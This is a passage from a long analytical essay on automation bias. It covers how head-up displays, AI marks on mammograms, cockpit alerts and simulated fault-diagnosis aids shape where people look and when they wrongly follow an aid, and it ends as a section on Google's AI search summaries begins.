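A less precise mark may therefore be safer when the aid is unreliable. Warden's dissertation cites experiments by Greenwood and Parasuraman in which small, exact cues worked best when they were reliable, and larger, vaguer ones when they were not. The search formula suggests that vagueness need not waste much time. With Warden and colleagues' estimates, a mark that narrowed the search to the target and ten other objects would lead to an average search of

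4.6 + (10 × 0.29)/2 ≈ 6.1 seconds,

compared with 4.9 for a perfect arrow and 10 for no cue. The user would keep about four of the five seconds saved and still inspect about five other objects on the way. This is one argument for graded highlights, which show how likely each area is to matter instead of picking out a single spot.

### Are the extra misses worth it?

The benefits of correct marks are large. NUILab, a laboratory that studies such displays, reports that a line leading the eye to the target saved 7.47 seconds when people searched for several targets all around them. The Flight Safety Foundation concluded in 1990 that head-up guidance could probably have prevented 31% of the civil jet accidents it studied from 1959 to 1989. That figure is a judgement about past accidents, made when few airliners had the equipment, but it gives an idea of how many accidents better routine flying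 might prevent.

Whether the benefits justify the extra misses depends on how often something important goes unmarked. Suppose an unexpected hazard appears outside the window on a share q of landings, the display raises the chance of missing it by d, and a miss does harm H. The display is worthwhile on average if the harm it prevents on a typical landing is greater than

q × d × H.

In the pooled simulator results, d, the increase in the chance of missing a hazard, was about 0.09 for head-up displays and 0.22 for highway-in-the-sky displays. If a hazard appeared on one landing in 10,000, a head-up display would cause one extra miss in about 111,000 landings, and a highway-in-the-sky display would cause one in about 45,000. Not every miss would end in a crash, since another pilot or a controller might notice the hazard in time.

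When a hazard is rarer, q is lower, so the display does less harm on average. But people who have never met an unmarked hazard are less likely to look for one, which may raise d, as it seems to have done in Nicoll's experiments. A display can therefore be worth having overall and still be most dangerous the first time something important appears unmarked.

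## How does AI change the way radiologists search a mammogram?

A screening mammogram usually consists of four X-ray images, two of each breast. A radiologist searches them for signs of cancer and decides whether to recall the woman for further tests. Software can mark suspicious spots on the images. The radiologist can check a mark by looking at the tissue under it, but has to search the rest of the breast to find a cancer the software did not mark. Radiologists decide for themselves when to stop searching, so marks could lead them to stop too early.

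### The older detection software

Hospitals used marking software, known as computer-aided detection (CAD), long before the current generation of AI. American hospitals adopted it on a large scale, but studies of hundreds of thousands of women later failed to show the expected benefit, as the breast radiologist Filippo Pesapane recounts in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*

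In *Effects of Incorrect Computer-Aided Detection (CAD) Output on Human Decision-Making in Mammography*, Alberdi and colleagues (2004) found that readers without CAD detected 46% of the cancers that the software had left unmarked, while readers with CAD detected only 21%. The researchers recorded the readers' decisions but not where they looked, so it is unclear whether the readers with CAD never looked at the unmarked cancers or looked and took the missing mark as a sign that the tissue was normal.

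Eye-tracking studies partly support the first explanation. *Improving Screening Mammography Interpretation* (Gommers, 2026) describes a study by Drew and colleagues in which people using CAD searched a smaller area than people without it. In another study, by Klein and colleagues, CAD improved performance but led to fewer eye movements and shorter searches. These studies mostly used older software or people who were not radiologists.

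People may stop searching early partly because they don't clearly remember where they have looked, so it is hard to tell when they have finished. Moher, Delos Reyes and Drew (2024), in *Cue relevance drives early quitting in visual search*, argue that cues relevant to the task make people quit sooner. In *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, people missed fewer cancers when the marks appeared only after they had searched the image themselves, which is consistent with this argument.

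### Twelve radiologists with a modern AI

*Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (Gommers, Verboom and colleagues, July 2025) tracked the eyes of 12 Dutch screening radiologists. Each read mammograms from 150 women, half of whom had cancer, first without AI and then, at least 52 days later, with it. The AI gave each suspicious region a score from 1 to 100, and the highest score determined the woman's risk category. Radiologists saw this category as soon as they opened a case and could click a button to display the marked regions and their scores.

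The researchers measured the area covered by drawing a circle with a radius of 2.5 degrees of visual angle around each fixation. They measured accuracy with the AUC, the chance that a radiologist gives a randomly chosen cancer case a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen normal case. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1.

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (AUC) | 0.93 | 0.97 |
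| Cancer cases recalled | 81.7% | 87.2% |
| Normal cases not recalled | 89.0% | 91.1% |
| Reading time | 29.4 s | 30.8 s |
| Breast area covered | 11.1% | 9.5% |
| Time spent looking at cancers | 4.4 s | 5.4 s |
| Time before first look at a cancer | 3.4 s | 3.8 s |

With AI, radiologists were more accurate as measured by AUC, covered about a seventh less of the breast, and spent about a second longer on the cancers. These differences were statistically significant, and the others were not. Gommers and colleagues describe this as a more efficient search.

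Without AI, the radiologists recalled 82% of the cancer cases while their fixation circles covered only 11% of the breast. They must have ruled out much of the tissue using peripheral vision, so a fall in coverage doesn't show that they ignored the tissue outside the circles. Experienced radiologists also tend to cover less of an image than novices and diagnose it better.

The marks are probably not the only reason coverage fell. When the AI put a case in the low-risk category, radiologists read it in 20.1 seconds on average, compared with 25.1 without AI. They slowed down on cases in the second-highest category, from 36.7 seconds to 47.2, which is why the overall average barely changed. In RSNA's *AI Helps Radiologists Spot More Lesions in Mammograms* (2025), a press release about the study, Gommers suggested that a low score reassured the radiologists. Reassurance could shorten a search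 even if no mark drew the eye. The study doesn't break down coverage by risk category, so we can't tell how much of the fall came from these quicker readings.

Radiologists did not reach the cancers sooner with AI, perhaps because many searched as usual before displaying the AI's marks. Their search covered 7.5% of the breast before they displayed the marks and 4.7% afterwards. Gommers and colleagues take this as a sign that letting radiologists choose when to see the marks preserves their own search. But coverage would probably have been lower late in a reading anyway, since by then radiologists had examined the parts that interested them.

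The radiologists whose coverage fell most with AI did not tend to improve most, although we would expect them to if the narrower search caused the gain in accuracy. In the individual results in Gommers's thesis, the correlation between the change in coverage and the change in AUC is about −0.02. The radiologist who improved most covered slightly more of the breast with AI than without. Extra time spent on cancers was only weakly correlated with improvement, at about 0.18. Twelve radiologists are too few to rule out a moderate relationship, but these figures give no evidence that looking at less of the breast was itself useful.

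### Did the radiologists look at the cancers they missed?

The researchers also sorted the missed cancers by whether the radiologist had looked at the area around the cancer and for how long, using a long-standing scheme from research on X-ray reading. In a search error, the radiologist never looks directly at that area. In the other two types, the radiologist looks there but doesn't recall the woman for more tests. It is a recognition error if the look lasts a second or less, and a decision error if it lasts longer.

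Radiologists failed to recall women with cancer in 165 of 900 readings without AI and 115 of 900 with it. The reported percentages give roughly these numbers:

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Search errors | 21 | 10 |
| Recognition errors | 50 | 24 |
| Decision errors | 94 | 81 |

About three quarters of the improvement came from cancers that radiologists had previously not looked at or had looked at only briefly, as one would expect if the AI directed their eyes to places they might have neglected. However, the mix of error types did not change significantly.

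Even without AI, radiologists had looked near the cancer in nearly nine out of ten misses, and for over a second in more than half of all misses, so finding the right place was seldom the main difficulty. Misses after more than a second of looking are counted as decision errors, but that boundary is a convention, and in some of these cases the radiologist may still have looked at the cancer without noticing it. The researchers reached the same conclusions with other boundaries.

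Gommers and colleagues warn that lower coverage could make radiologists miss cancers that the AI has also missed. Their study could hardly test this because the AI was so accurate. It put none of the 75 cancer cases in the low-risk category, and its AUC alone was 0.99, higher than that of radiologists using it. Only four cancer cases scored in the second-lowest category, and radiologists recalled these in 22 of 48 readings without AI and 19 of 48 with it. One of these four women was recalled by eight radiologists without AI but only four with it. These results suggest possible harm, but four cases are too few to establish it.

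### When the AI misses the cancer

Taib, Chen and colleagues studied what radiologists do when the AI is wrong (*Radiology*, July 2026). *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) summarises the study. Ten readers from the British screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 cases twice, first without AI and then, six weeks later, with AI marks. An eye tracker recorded where they looked in both rounds. The AI marked any area it scored at least 10 out of 100 for suspicion.

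The researchers chose cases on which the AI was often wrong. It had missed the cancer in 14 of the 40 cancer cases and had marked something in 14 of the 20 normal ones. On the 14 cancers the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancer cases they recalled) fell from 71% in the first round, without AI, to 39% in the second, with it, or from ten cancers to five or six.

When the AI wrongly marked healthy tissue on normal mammograms, readers still recalled fewer healthy women than they did without AI. They correctly cleared a median of 39% of these cases with AI and 21% without it. The low scores beside some marks may have reassured them. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, a trade-press article about the study, shows a normal mammogram with three marks, two scored 35 and one scored 10. Six of the ten readers wanted to recall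 the woman when they read the mammogram without AI, but only two did when they read it with AI.

The changes in gaze were much smaller. On the cancers that the AI had missed, readers made 0.47 fixations a second without AI and 0.44 with it. The average fixation also shortened from 0.56 seconds to 0.54 on some cases. The researchers' abstract says these were normal cases that the AI had wrongly marked, but AuntMinnie says they were the missed cancers. The abstract is probably right, because *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) quotes the researchers describing a "quicker, more superficial review" of the wrong marks.

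If the shorter fixations belong to the normal cases, the only reported change in gaze on the missed cancers is the fall of 0.03 fixations a second. Readers would also have looked slightly more briefly at wrong marks while getting better at dismissing them, so a shorter look would not always have led to worse judgment.

### Can so small a change explain so large a loss?

Taib and colleagues attribute the missed cancers to radiologists putting less effort into the search, and Pesapane writes that the eye-tracking data "explained the mechanism". However, a rough calculation suggests that the number of fixations alone can't explain the missed cancers.

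Suppose that each fixation has the same independent chance of revealing the cancer, and that readers spend equally long on each case in both rounds. Without AI, they miss 29% of the cancers. If they make 0.44 fixations a second instead of 0.47, the share they miss should become

0.29^(0.44/0.47) ≈ 0.31.

Sensitivity would therefore fall from 71% to about 69%, not to 39%. For this model to produce 39%, readers would have to make about 60% fewer fixations, but they made about 6% fewer per second. Total fixations would have fallen further if readers also finished these cases much sooner, but the published summaries do not give reading times for the missed cancers in each round.

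However, some fixations matter more than others, so a small change in the average could hide a large change at one crucial spot. A reader who skipped only the area around the cancer would make just one or two fewer fixations but would still miss it. Checking for this requires the classification that Gommers and colleagues used, which shows whether readers looked near the missed cancers and for how long. Without it, we can't tell whether a reader's search never reached the cancer or the reader saw it and dismissed it because it had no mark.

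The fixation rate may also leave out much of what readers looked at. The eye tracker recorded about one fixation every two seconds, each lasting about half a second, so the recorded fixations covered only about a quarter of the reading time. The N-SEEV model, by comparison, assumes two fixations a second. The eye tracker's software may have counted only steady looks at certain areas. If so, the figures would be a poor measure of how much readers searched.

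Another possibility is that readers became more reluctant to recall anyone in the second round. That would make them miss more cancers and clear more healthy women, and both happened. On the normal cases with wrong marks, the recall rate fell from 79% to 61%. The standard statistical model of detection assumes that a reader's suspicion varies along a bell curve and that the reader recalls a woman when it passes a threshold. In this model, the fall in recalls corresponds to raising the threshold by about 0.53 standard deviations. The same increase for the missed cancers would lower sensitivity from 71% to about 51%, so general reluctance could account for about 20 of the 32 percentage points by which sensitivity fell.

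This calculation assumes that the wrong marks themselves had no effect on readers. The general reluctance to recall women was greater than calculated if the marks pushed readers towards recalling healthy women, and smaller if the marks' low scores reassured them. The readers' results on the 26 cancers that the AI marked correctly would help to settle this, because reluctance alone should have lowered sensitivity on those too.

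### The order of the sessions

In both mammography studies, every reader saw the cases first without AI and then with it, so a change between the sessions may come from reading the same images again. Gommers and colleagues reused the unaided readings from an earlier experiment, for which the radiologists had read the same mammograms in three different orders. Some images may have been vaguely familiar by the time they used the AI. Nobody had told them which women had cancer, but people can search a familiar image faster without consciously remembering it.

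A study of chest X-rays reversed the order of the readings and found the opposite change in coverage. In *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display* (Matsumoto, Kikuchi and colleagues, 2026), three radiologists read 180 images, 120 of which showed a single lump in the lung. They first read the images with boxes marking suspected lumps, then read them again without boxes at least two weeks later. The researchers had placed the boxes by hand to imitate an AI that is right 80% of the time, and told the radiologists its accuracy.

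The researchers analysed gaze only for the 96 lumps that the boxes marked correctly. With the boxes, radiologists took 4.9 seconds longer per image, and their gaze covered 10.5 percentage points more of the lungs. They also first looked at the lump 1.3 seconds sooner and spent 1.3 seconds longer looking at it. Matsumoto and colleagues describe this as finding the lump fast and then verifying it thoroughly.

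The chest and mammography studies differ in many ways that could explain their conflicting results on coverage. In the chest study, each X-ray was a single image, the boxes were visible from the start, and Matsumoto and colleagues measured coverage by the path of the gaze rather than by circles around fixations. But in both studies radiologists covered less in the second session, whether or not they had the aid, so some of the change may come from familiarity or boredom rather than from the aid.

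Familiarity doesn't explain everything. Radiologists in both studies looked at the abnormality for longer when they had marks, regardless of which session came first, so the marks are the more likely cause of that effect. According to Hall, the readers in Taib and colleagues' study changed their gaze only on cases where the AI was wrong. If they had just searched less the second time, their gaze should have changed on the other cases too, although a fixation rate would not show a change in where they looked.

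Matsumoto and colleagues' study also shows that averaging across radiologists can be misleading. Twelve of the images contained a lump but had no box, even in the session with boxes. Two of the radiologists did slightly better on these images in that session, while the third found only two of the 12 lumps, compared with eight in the session without boxes. The third radiologist spent around five seconds per image, compared with about 13 to 15 for the others, and accepted most of the boxes that marked healthy tissue. Yet on the correctly marked images, this radiologist, too, looked at more of the lungs when boxes were shown. A radiologist can therefore search more widely when the aid is right and still depend on it heavily when it marks nothing.

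### Randomising the order

In a second experiment by Gommers's group, nine Dutch radiologists read 150 mammograms three times: without AI, with AI marks on request, and with AI marks displayed immediately. The researchers randomised the order of these sessions for each radiologist, which avoided the problem of a fixed order, and deliberately included many cases on which the AI was wrong.

On the 102 cases where the AI was right, the radiologists' AUC rose from 0.90 without AI to 0.97 with it. On the 48 where it was wrong, their AUC fell from 0.38 to 0.23 with marks on request and 0.21 with immediate marks. All these changes were statistically significant. An AUC below 0.5 means that, even without AI, the radiologists tended to find the normal cases in this second group more suspicious than the cancers.

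The published percentages imply that the AI missed nine of the cancers. The nine radiologists detected these cancers in 22 of 81 readings without AI, 16 when they could request the AI's marks and 10 when the marks appeared immediately. The numbers are too small for these differences to be statistically significant, but they are in the same direction as Taib and colleagues' result. The differences and the drop in AUC together make it unlikely that session order explains all of the harm from wrong AI output.

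Without AI, the readers in Taib and colleagues' study found 71% of the cancers that the AI had missed, compared with 27% in Gommers's experiment, so using the AI could make them miss a larger share of these cancers. The harm from an AI missing a cancer depends partly on whether the radiologist would have found it alone, so the AI's misses matter most when the cancers are easy for people to find.

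Gommers's group also tracked the radiologists' eyes in the second experiment but had not yet analysed the recordings when she published her thesis. The recordings could show whether the radiologists failed to look at the nine missed cancers or looked at them and decided against recall. That would help establish whether reduced attention causes the errors or only accompanies them.

### How often can the AI afford to miss?

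The two main studies suggest that when radiologists search more narrowly or lightly, they are more accurate if the AI is nearly always right but miss cancers if it is often wrong. Whether a screening programme benefits overall therefore depends on how many cancers the AI misses.

In Gommers and colleagues' first study, radiologists recalled about 6.2 percentage points more of the cancers that the AI had placed in its two highest risk categories. In Taib and colleagues' study, they recalled 32 points fewer of those it had missed. If m is the share of cancers that the AI misses, and these figures held in one programme, the AI would increase the number of cancers found when

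6.2 × (1 − m) > 32 × m,

or when it misses fewer than about 16% of them. If only 12 of the 32 points were due to the AI, as the calculation about general reluctance suggests, the threshold would rise to about 34%. These thresholds combine studies with different software and readers, and they leave out false alarms, so they give only a rough idea of the trade-off. In Taib and colleagues' test set, the AI missed 35% of the cancers, because the researchers had chosen cases to produce that many mistakes.

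Neither study shows how radiologists search in everyday screening, where they find cancer in fewer than one in 100 women. Half the women in one study and two thirds in the other had cancer. Radiologists who rarely see a cancer are more likely to miss one, with or without AI. They may also have more reason to trust a low AI score, since nearly all women who get one are healthy. But they usually have earlier mammograms for comparison, which Gommers and colleagues did not provide.

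Results from real screening programmes are more encouraging. Gommers reports that in MASAI, a randomised trial in Sweden, screening with AI found 29% more cancers than the standard procedure and reduced radiologists' workload by 44%. The AI marked suspicious areas, but it also determined whether one or two radiologists read each mammogram. The trial therefore can't show how the marks affected the radiologists' search, or how many of the cancers the AI missed radiologists would have found without it.

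## How can people inspect contradicting evidence and still follow the aid?

In a 1998 study by Mosier and colleagues, every pilot who received a false engine-fire message during a simulated flight shut down the engine ("virtually all", according to Aviation Today). Afterwards, 67% reported at least one supporting sign of fire, though no such signs had appeared. Mosier (2009) calls this "phantom memory" in *Searching for coherence in a correspondence world*. She adds that pilots used the imagined signs to justify the shutdown, and that the same thing happened in a study published in 2001.

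A pilot could have formed a phantom memory by glancing at the other instruments and seeing what he expected to see, or by never looking and filling in the missing signs when asked to explain himself. Since the pilots knew that the message alone was not enough, anyone who had shut down the engine had a motive to believe that he had seen something more. We can't tell from their reports which of these happened. Researchers therefore can't find out whether people checked the evidence just by asking them, since a pilot who sincerely remembers confirming the fire may not have confirmed it.

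Another result from the 1998 study is open to the same doubt. Pilots who said they felt accountable for how they used the automation double-checked it more often and made fewer errors. But when the experimenters tried to make pilots feel accountable, their performance did not change significantly. Feeling accountable may make pilots more careful, or pilots who had already been careful may have said afterwards that they felt accountable.

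An earlier simulation showed that an aid can strongly affect which engine pilots choose to shut down. In *Electronic Checklists*, Mosier, Palmer and Degani (1992) gave pilots a problem in which the automated monitor indicated severe damage to one engine while the traditional instruments pointed to the other. Of the pilots using an electronic checklist that sensed the state of the aircraft, 75% shut down the wrong engine, compared with 25% of those using a paper checklist. The instruments were clear enough for most pilots to choose correctly, at least when they had to work through the checklist themselves. It is unknown whether the pilots who shut down the wrong engine with the electronic checklist ignored the instruments or read and overruled them, because either would have led to the same choice.

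### Three routes to the same mistake

A person can follow wrong advice after checking the evidence incompletely, checking it inattentively, or discounting it. Suppose the aid in AutoCAMS, the simulated life-support system, diagnoses a fault that would leave the nitrogen flow at its standard level, when the flow is actually much lower. A student who checks incompletely never opens the flow reading. A student who checks inattentively opens it but doesn't take in that the flow is low. A student who discounts the evidence knows that the flow is low and accepts the diagnosis anyway.

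An incomplete check corresponds to the weak form of automation bias described by Jovchevski and colleagues, and discounting corresponds to the strong form. An inattentive check fits neither definition well, because the person has looked at the evidence without noticing that it contradicts the aid. Requiring people to open every reading would prevent only the errors caused by incomplete checks.

### Opening everything and still being wrong

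Manzey's group in Berlin first noticed the problem in the experiment in which 18 of 42 students followed the aid's only wrong diagnosis. The click records showed that 11 of the 18 had opened every reading they needed to see that the diagnosis was wrong. The other seven had skipped some of those readings. The error rate did not clearly depend on how much of the work the aid did. Six of 14 students made the error when the aid only diagnosed faults, seven of 14 when it also listed the right actions, and five of 14 when it carried them out.

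Seven of the 42 students had not checked fully, so at most 35 had. At least 11 of those 35, or 31%, still followed the wrong diagnosis, while only one of the 14 students who worked without an aid misdiagnosed the same fault. Students seem to have read the evidence less effectively when an answer was already on the screen than when they had to find it themselves, although 14 students are too few to measure the difference well.

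Manzey and colleagues then compared how long students had spent on each reading they opened. While the aid was still giving correct diagnoses, students who would later follow its wrong diagnosis spent about as long per reading as those who would catch it. When the wrong diagnosis appeared, the students who caught it spent much longer on each reading, while those who followed it spent no longer than before.

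Manzey and colleagues concluded that many of these students had kept opening the readings, as their training required, but had stopped paying attention to them. They thought it unlikely that the students had misunderstood the readings, because the students were well trained and the readings clearly contradicted the aid. They also doubted that the students had knowingly discounted the contradiction, since a person who notices one usually spends time on it. Mosier describes a 2007 experiment that supports this assumption. Pilots who faced conflicting information took longer to reach a diagnosis and examined and double-checked more of the evidence, although time pressure made them less thorough and less accurate.

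The timing comparison covers all 18 students who made the error, including seven who had not opened everything, so it doesn't show how long the other 11 spent on the readings that mattered. The students who caught the error may also have slowed down only after noticing it, because they then had to work out the right diagnosis themselves. In that case, their extra time doesn't show that they had looked more carefully in the first place.

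The balance between routes also varies a great deal across experiments. In Bahner and colleagues' study, about 80% of the students who followed the wrong diagnosis had left something unopened, compared with 39% here. This difference is expected when one group checks much more than another, because if nearly everyone opens nearly everything, most of those who make an error will have opened everything too. So no single percentage can describe how often inattentive checking is to blame.

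### Stopping the simulation to ask

Clicks alone don't show whether someone checked the evidence inattentively or discounted what they saw, but the questions that Reichenbach and colleagues asked straight after the wrong diagnosis can help tell the two apart. Eleven of their 88 students had accepted that diagnosis.

| What the student did before accepting the wrong diagnosis | Students |
|---|---|
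| Left some necessary readings unopened | 6 |
| Opened them all, but could not report correctly what they showed | 4 |
| Opened them all and reported the contradiction | 1 |

Three of the four students who gave a wrong report said the nitrogen flow was at its standard level, when it was much lower. The fourth had opened two readings but could not say how they were related, and only this relation could reveal the fault. The one student who knew about the contradiction could give no clear reason for following the aid.

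These three mistaken reports resemble the pilots' phantom memories, because a standard flow is what the aid's wrong diagnosis implied. But the experimenters had a record of what the students opened, so we know the true reading was on their screens, whereas a pilot who "remembered" a sign of fire may never have looked for it.

The group published this experiment in 2010 and again in 2012, as the second of two experiments. The first of those two, with the 42 aided students, appears to be one the group presented at a conference in 2008. So the four reports probably describe two experiments, in which 29 people followed a wrong diagnosis and 16 of them had opened everything needed to check it. Of those 16, only the five in the second experiment answered questions about what they had seen.

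### Did they fail to see, or fail to remember?

The students answered the questions after making their decisions, so a wrong answer may reflect a failure of memory rather than attention. A student might have seen that the flow was low, failed to realise what it meant and forgotten it. When questioned, the student could then have inferred from the aid's diagnosis that the flow was standard, because the diagnosed fault leaves it at that level. The experimenters also asked students what the aid had diagnosed, which may have encouraged this reasoning.

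Ordinary forgetting does not fully explain the wrong reports. Of the 77 students who correctly rejected the diagnosis, only four (about 5%) could not recall all the necessary readings they had opened. Five students checked all the necessary readings but still made the error. At the same rate of forgetting, we would expect at most one of them to give a wrong report, but four did. Five people is a tiny group, yet a difference this large would arise by chance only about one time in 5,000, according to an exact test.

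A more serious problem is that the 77 students had a reason to remember the readings the experimenters asked about. They had rejected the aid's diagnosis, most of them presumably because of those readings, and people remember a surprising number that changed their minds better than one that seemed routine. A fairer comparison would be with students who had just accepted a correct diagnosis, since the readings would have seemed equally routine to them. If many of those students also misreported the readings, poor recall would be normal after any routine check, and would not show that the students who made the error had been unusually inattentive.

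The four students who were right but could not recall everything had evidently taken in enough of the evidence to reject a wrong diagnosis. Failing the memory test therefore doesn't prove that a person took nothing in.

The computer recorded the timing data in the first experiment before anyone asked a question, so later forgetting can't explain why the students who made the error didn't slow down. But a student who saw the low flow and dismissed it at once would not have slowed down either. The two kinds of evidence have different weaknesses and both suggest inattentive checking, which makes that explanation more credible than either would alone. However, nobody applied both measures to the same students.

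The student who could not relate two readings may simply have had trouble keeping the first in mind while opening the second, which AutoCAMS requires for any comparison. The student could have paid attention to each reading without ever comparing them. The contradiction might have been obvious on a panel that displayed both side by side.

### Is this inattentional blindness?

Manzey and colleagues compare inattentive checking to inattentional blindness, in which people can overlook something unexpected even while looking straight at it. Arien Mack and Irvin Rock published the book *Inattentional Blindness* in 1998. Manzey and colleagues also cite Sarter's study of airline pilots who misread mode labels.

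The surgeons who overlooked a screw in a model cadaver are not an exact analogy for the AutoCAMS students. The surgeons were not looking for a screw, and nothing in their task led them to expect one, whereas the students had deliberately clicked on the nitrogen flow to read it. The students had noticed that there was a reading, since three of them could say what they thought it had shown. But they got its value wrong, and in each case the wrong value agreed with the aid. This looks more like remembering what they strongly expected to see than like blindness to an unexpected object.

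Mosier gives a similar explanation for phantom memory. She distinguishes two standards for a good judgment: correspondence, meaning the judgment matches the outside world, and coherence, meaning the pieces of information fit together. Pilots once relied mostly on correspondence, judging distances and heights through the window. In a modern cockpit, they can rarely check the displays against the outside world, so they depend on coherence and must notice when one display disagrees with the others. Mosier argues that experience can mislead pilots by creating a "false coherence", in which they see what they expect rather than what is there.

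In 1992, an Airbus A320 hit a mountain near Strasbourg, several miles short of the airport. Investigators believe that the pilots meant to descend at an angle of 3.3 degrees but had the autopilot in a mode that controls vertical speed. The setting for the intended descent looked very much like "–33", which in that mode commanded a descent of 3,300 feet a minute. A pilot could have read the number correctly and still missed the error, because the number's meaning depended on the mode.

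The A320's automation was doing what the pilots had set it to do, so they weren't following bad advice. But the case suggests that "inattentive checking" may cover two failures. Some people don't take in the reading, while others read it correctly but don't work out that it conflicts with what they believe. A student who failed in the second way would have reported the low nitrogen flow and said that it fitted the diagnosis. None of the five full checkers did exactly that, although the student who couldn't relate the two readings came close.

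Mosier thinks display design contributes to such failures. Designers favour pictures and colours, which pilots can take in at a glance, but the numbers and modes behind them need step-by-step analysis. A glance can confirm that a display looks normal, but it's a poor way to discover that the display contradicts another one.

### Why would anyone overrule evidence they had understood?

Only one of the 11 students in Reichenbach and colleagues' experiment knowingly overruled the evidence. With so few students, the true share of people who do this could be from almost zero to about 41%, so the experiment can't show that discounting is rare, even in AutoCAMS.

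Skitka had tested discounting more directly by removing the need to check anything. Her NASA report describes a written scenario in which 70 students imagined flying a twin-engine aircraft after a loud bang. The computer indicated a fire in engine 1 and recommended shutting it down, but the gauges indicated that engine 1 was normal and engine 2 was failing. The students chose which engine to shut down in 18 versions of the story, which varied how often the computer and the gauges were correct and the distance to the nearest airport. Skitka scored each choice +1 if it followed the computer and −1 if it followed the gauges.

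The average score was 0.01, so the students as a group favoured neither source. They generally followed whichever was more reliable, and the distance to the airport made no significant difference. In a second scenario, 69 other students had to decide whether to stop a car, and the average score was −0.01. Skitka concluded that people make these errors because they fail to check other sources, rather than because they give a computer's information too much weight.

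Individual students did lean one way or the other. The most common average scores in the aircraft scenario were 0.33 and −0.33, which Skitka took as a sign that some people systematically prefer computers and others prefer gauges. The design suggests a milder interpretation. In six of the 18 versions, the computer and the gauges were equally reliable, in six the computer was better, and in six the gauges were better. A student who always chose the more reliable source and always broke ties in favour of the computer would follow the computer 12 times and the gauges six times, for an average of

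(12 − 6)/18 ≈ 0.33.

Breaking every tie in favour of the gauges would give −0.33. The two peaks are therefore what we would see if many students chose sensibly and each had a habit for breaking ties, where neither choice was better. Other patterns of choices could produce the same averages, but the peaks alone are not evidence that anyone discounted better information.

The scenarios suggest that students aren't generally willing to disregard gauges, at least when making imaginary decisions from stated percentages. We can't learn from them whether people in a real cockpit skip the evidence or look at it without taking it in, because the story stated both readings, which made either failure almost impossible.

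Following the aid against the evidence can also be the right decision. Suppose the aid is right with probability a and the person's reading of the evidence is right with probability g, independently of the aid. If the two disagree and one of them must be right, the probability that it's the aid is

a(1 − g) / [a(1 − g) + g(1 − a)].

Suppose an aid and a person answer the same yes-or-no question and make errors independently. If the aid is right 95% of the time and the person reads the evidence correctly 90% of the time, the aid is right in about 68% of their disagreements, so the person should follow it. If the person reads the evidence correctly 99% of the time, that figure falls to 16%. As in Skitka's scenarios, the better choice is the more reliable source.

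This may explain why discounting was uncommon in AutoCAMS, where a trained student could be nearly certain what a low flow reading meant. A faint shadow on a mammogram is harder to interpret. Gommers and colleagues found that radiologists had looked for more than a second near most of the cancers they missed, with or without AI. Some may have noticed something suspicious and dismissed it because the AI had given it a low score. Only one of 11 engineering students discounted the evidence in AutoCAMS, but that rate is a poor guide to how often people discount ambiguous evidence.

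Self-doubt may have a similar effect. Aviation Today suggests that a pilot who hasn't been following developments closely may assume that he has fallen behind, rather than that the computer is wrong. On this account, a person who has been neglecting the instruments can discount what they show when he finally looks at them, because he has good reason to distrust his own interpretation, and so he follows the aid.

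Pilots may also overrule evidence they can feel. Manzey and colleagues describe a 2001 study by Sarter and Schroeder in which pilots had to deal with ice on either the wings or the tail. Aids helped when their information was accurate, but when it was inaccurate, pilots did worse than they did without an aid, mainly because they followed its recommendation even though the aircraft's motion contradicted it. The harm was greater when the aid recommended a response than when it only identified where the ice was. Pilots can feel the aircraft move without opening a display, so an incomplete check can hardly explain these errors. They either didn't register what the motion meant or trusted the aid over it.

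### What one early failure changes

Reichenbach and colleagues also tested whether seeing the aid make one mistake protects people from the next. For half of their 88 students, the first diagnosis of the session was wrong. The alarm stayed red after a wrong repair, so even students who had followed the diagnosis could find out it was wrong. The aid then gave either five or 20 correct diagnoses before failing at the end.

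| | After 5 correct diagnoses | After 20 correct diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
| No earlier failure | 6 of 22 followed the wrong diagnosis | 3 of 22 |
| Failure at the start | 0 of 22 | 2 of 22 |

Overall, nine of the 44 students who had not seen an earlier failure made the error, compared with two of the 44 who had. Reichenbach and colleagues report this difference as statistically significant, but it is a difference of seven people, and by an exact test a gap this large would occur by chance about 5% of the time.

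Among students who had not seen the aid fail, fewer made the error after 20 correct diagnoses than after five, although the difference was not significant. This does not support the idea that people grow steadily more careless the longer an aid works well, at least over two hours.

The early failure also affected checking for longer than it affected trust. The students rated their trust in the aid on a ten-point scale before each half-hour block. Trust fell sharply after the failure and took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover. Students who had seen the failure kept checking slightly more thoroughly than the others throughout the session, even as their trust recovered. A user who reports trusting an aid as much as before may therefore still be checking it more carefully because of a failure hours earlier.

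Students who experienced an early failure opened only about five percentage points more of the necessary readings, which may not explain the whole reduction in errors. An early failure could also make people pay more attention to the readings they open, which a count of clicks would not show. Reichenbach and colleagues could have looked for this by comparing how students in the two groups came to make the error, but only two students made it after an early failure, too few to reveal a pattern.

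## Do AI-written answers replace reading the sources?

Since May 2024, Google has placed AI-written summaries, called AI Overviews, at the top of many search results pages in the United States. Each summary condenses several web pages into a short answer and links to some of them. Chat systems such as ChatGPT also write answers from web pages and list references.

An engine-fire message appears beside the gauges, so a pilot can read both. A search summary appears where the first links used to be, and the user has to click to see more than a line or two of each source. The AutoCAMS students had learned to diagnose faults by hand, so they could judge whether a diagnosis made sense, but someone who asks Google whether melatonin helps with jet lag usually doesn't know enough to judge the answer. Web pages are also sometimes wrong, whereas the gauges in Skitka's experiment were always accurate.

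The worry that AI answers replace reading combines three claims: people open fewer sources, they check less, and they end up with more false beliefs. Each claim needs its own evidence. Someone who reads a summary instead of a web page has opened one fewer source, but they may not be checking less, because they may never have checked web pages against anything. A person who never checks still ends up with true beliefs if the summaries are right.

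### Hiding Google's summaries

Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, tested whether Google's AI summaries lead people to open fewer sources. They recruited 1,065 people in the United States who used Google as their main search engine and Chrome as their only browser. Everyone installed a browser extension that recorded their searches and clicks for two weeks. For 374 randomly chosen people, the extension also removed the summaries and moved the other results up to fill the gap. Another 396 saw Google's normal page, and the remaining 295 went to AI Mode, Google's chat-style search.

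Few people could have guessed the study's purpose and changed their behaviour as a result, since over 95% of those in the first two groups said afterwards that they had noticed no change to Google or weren't sure.

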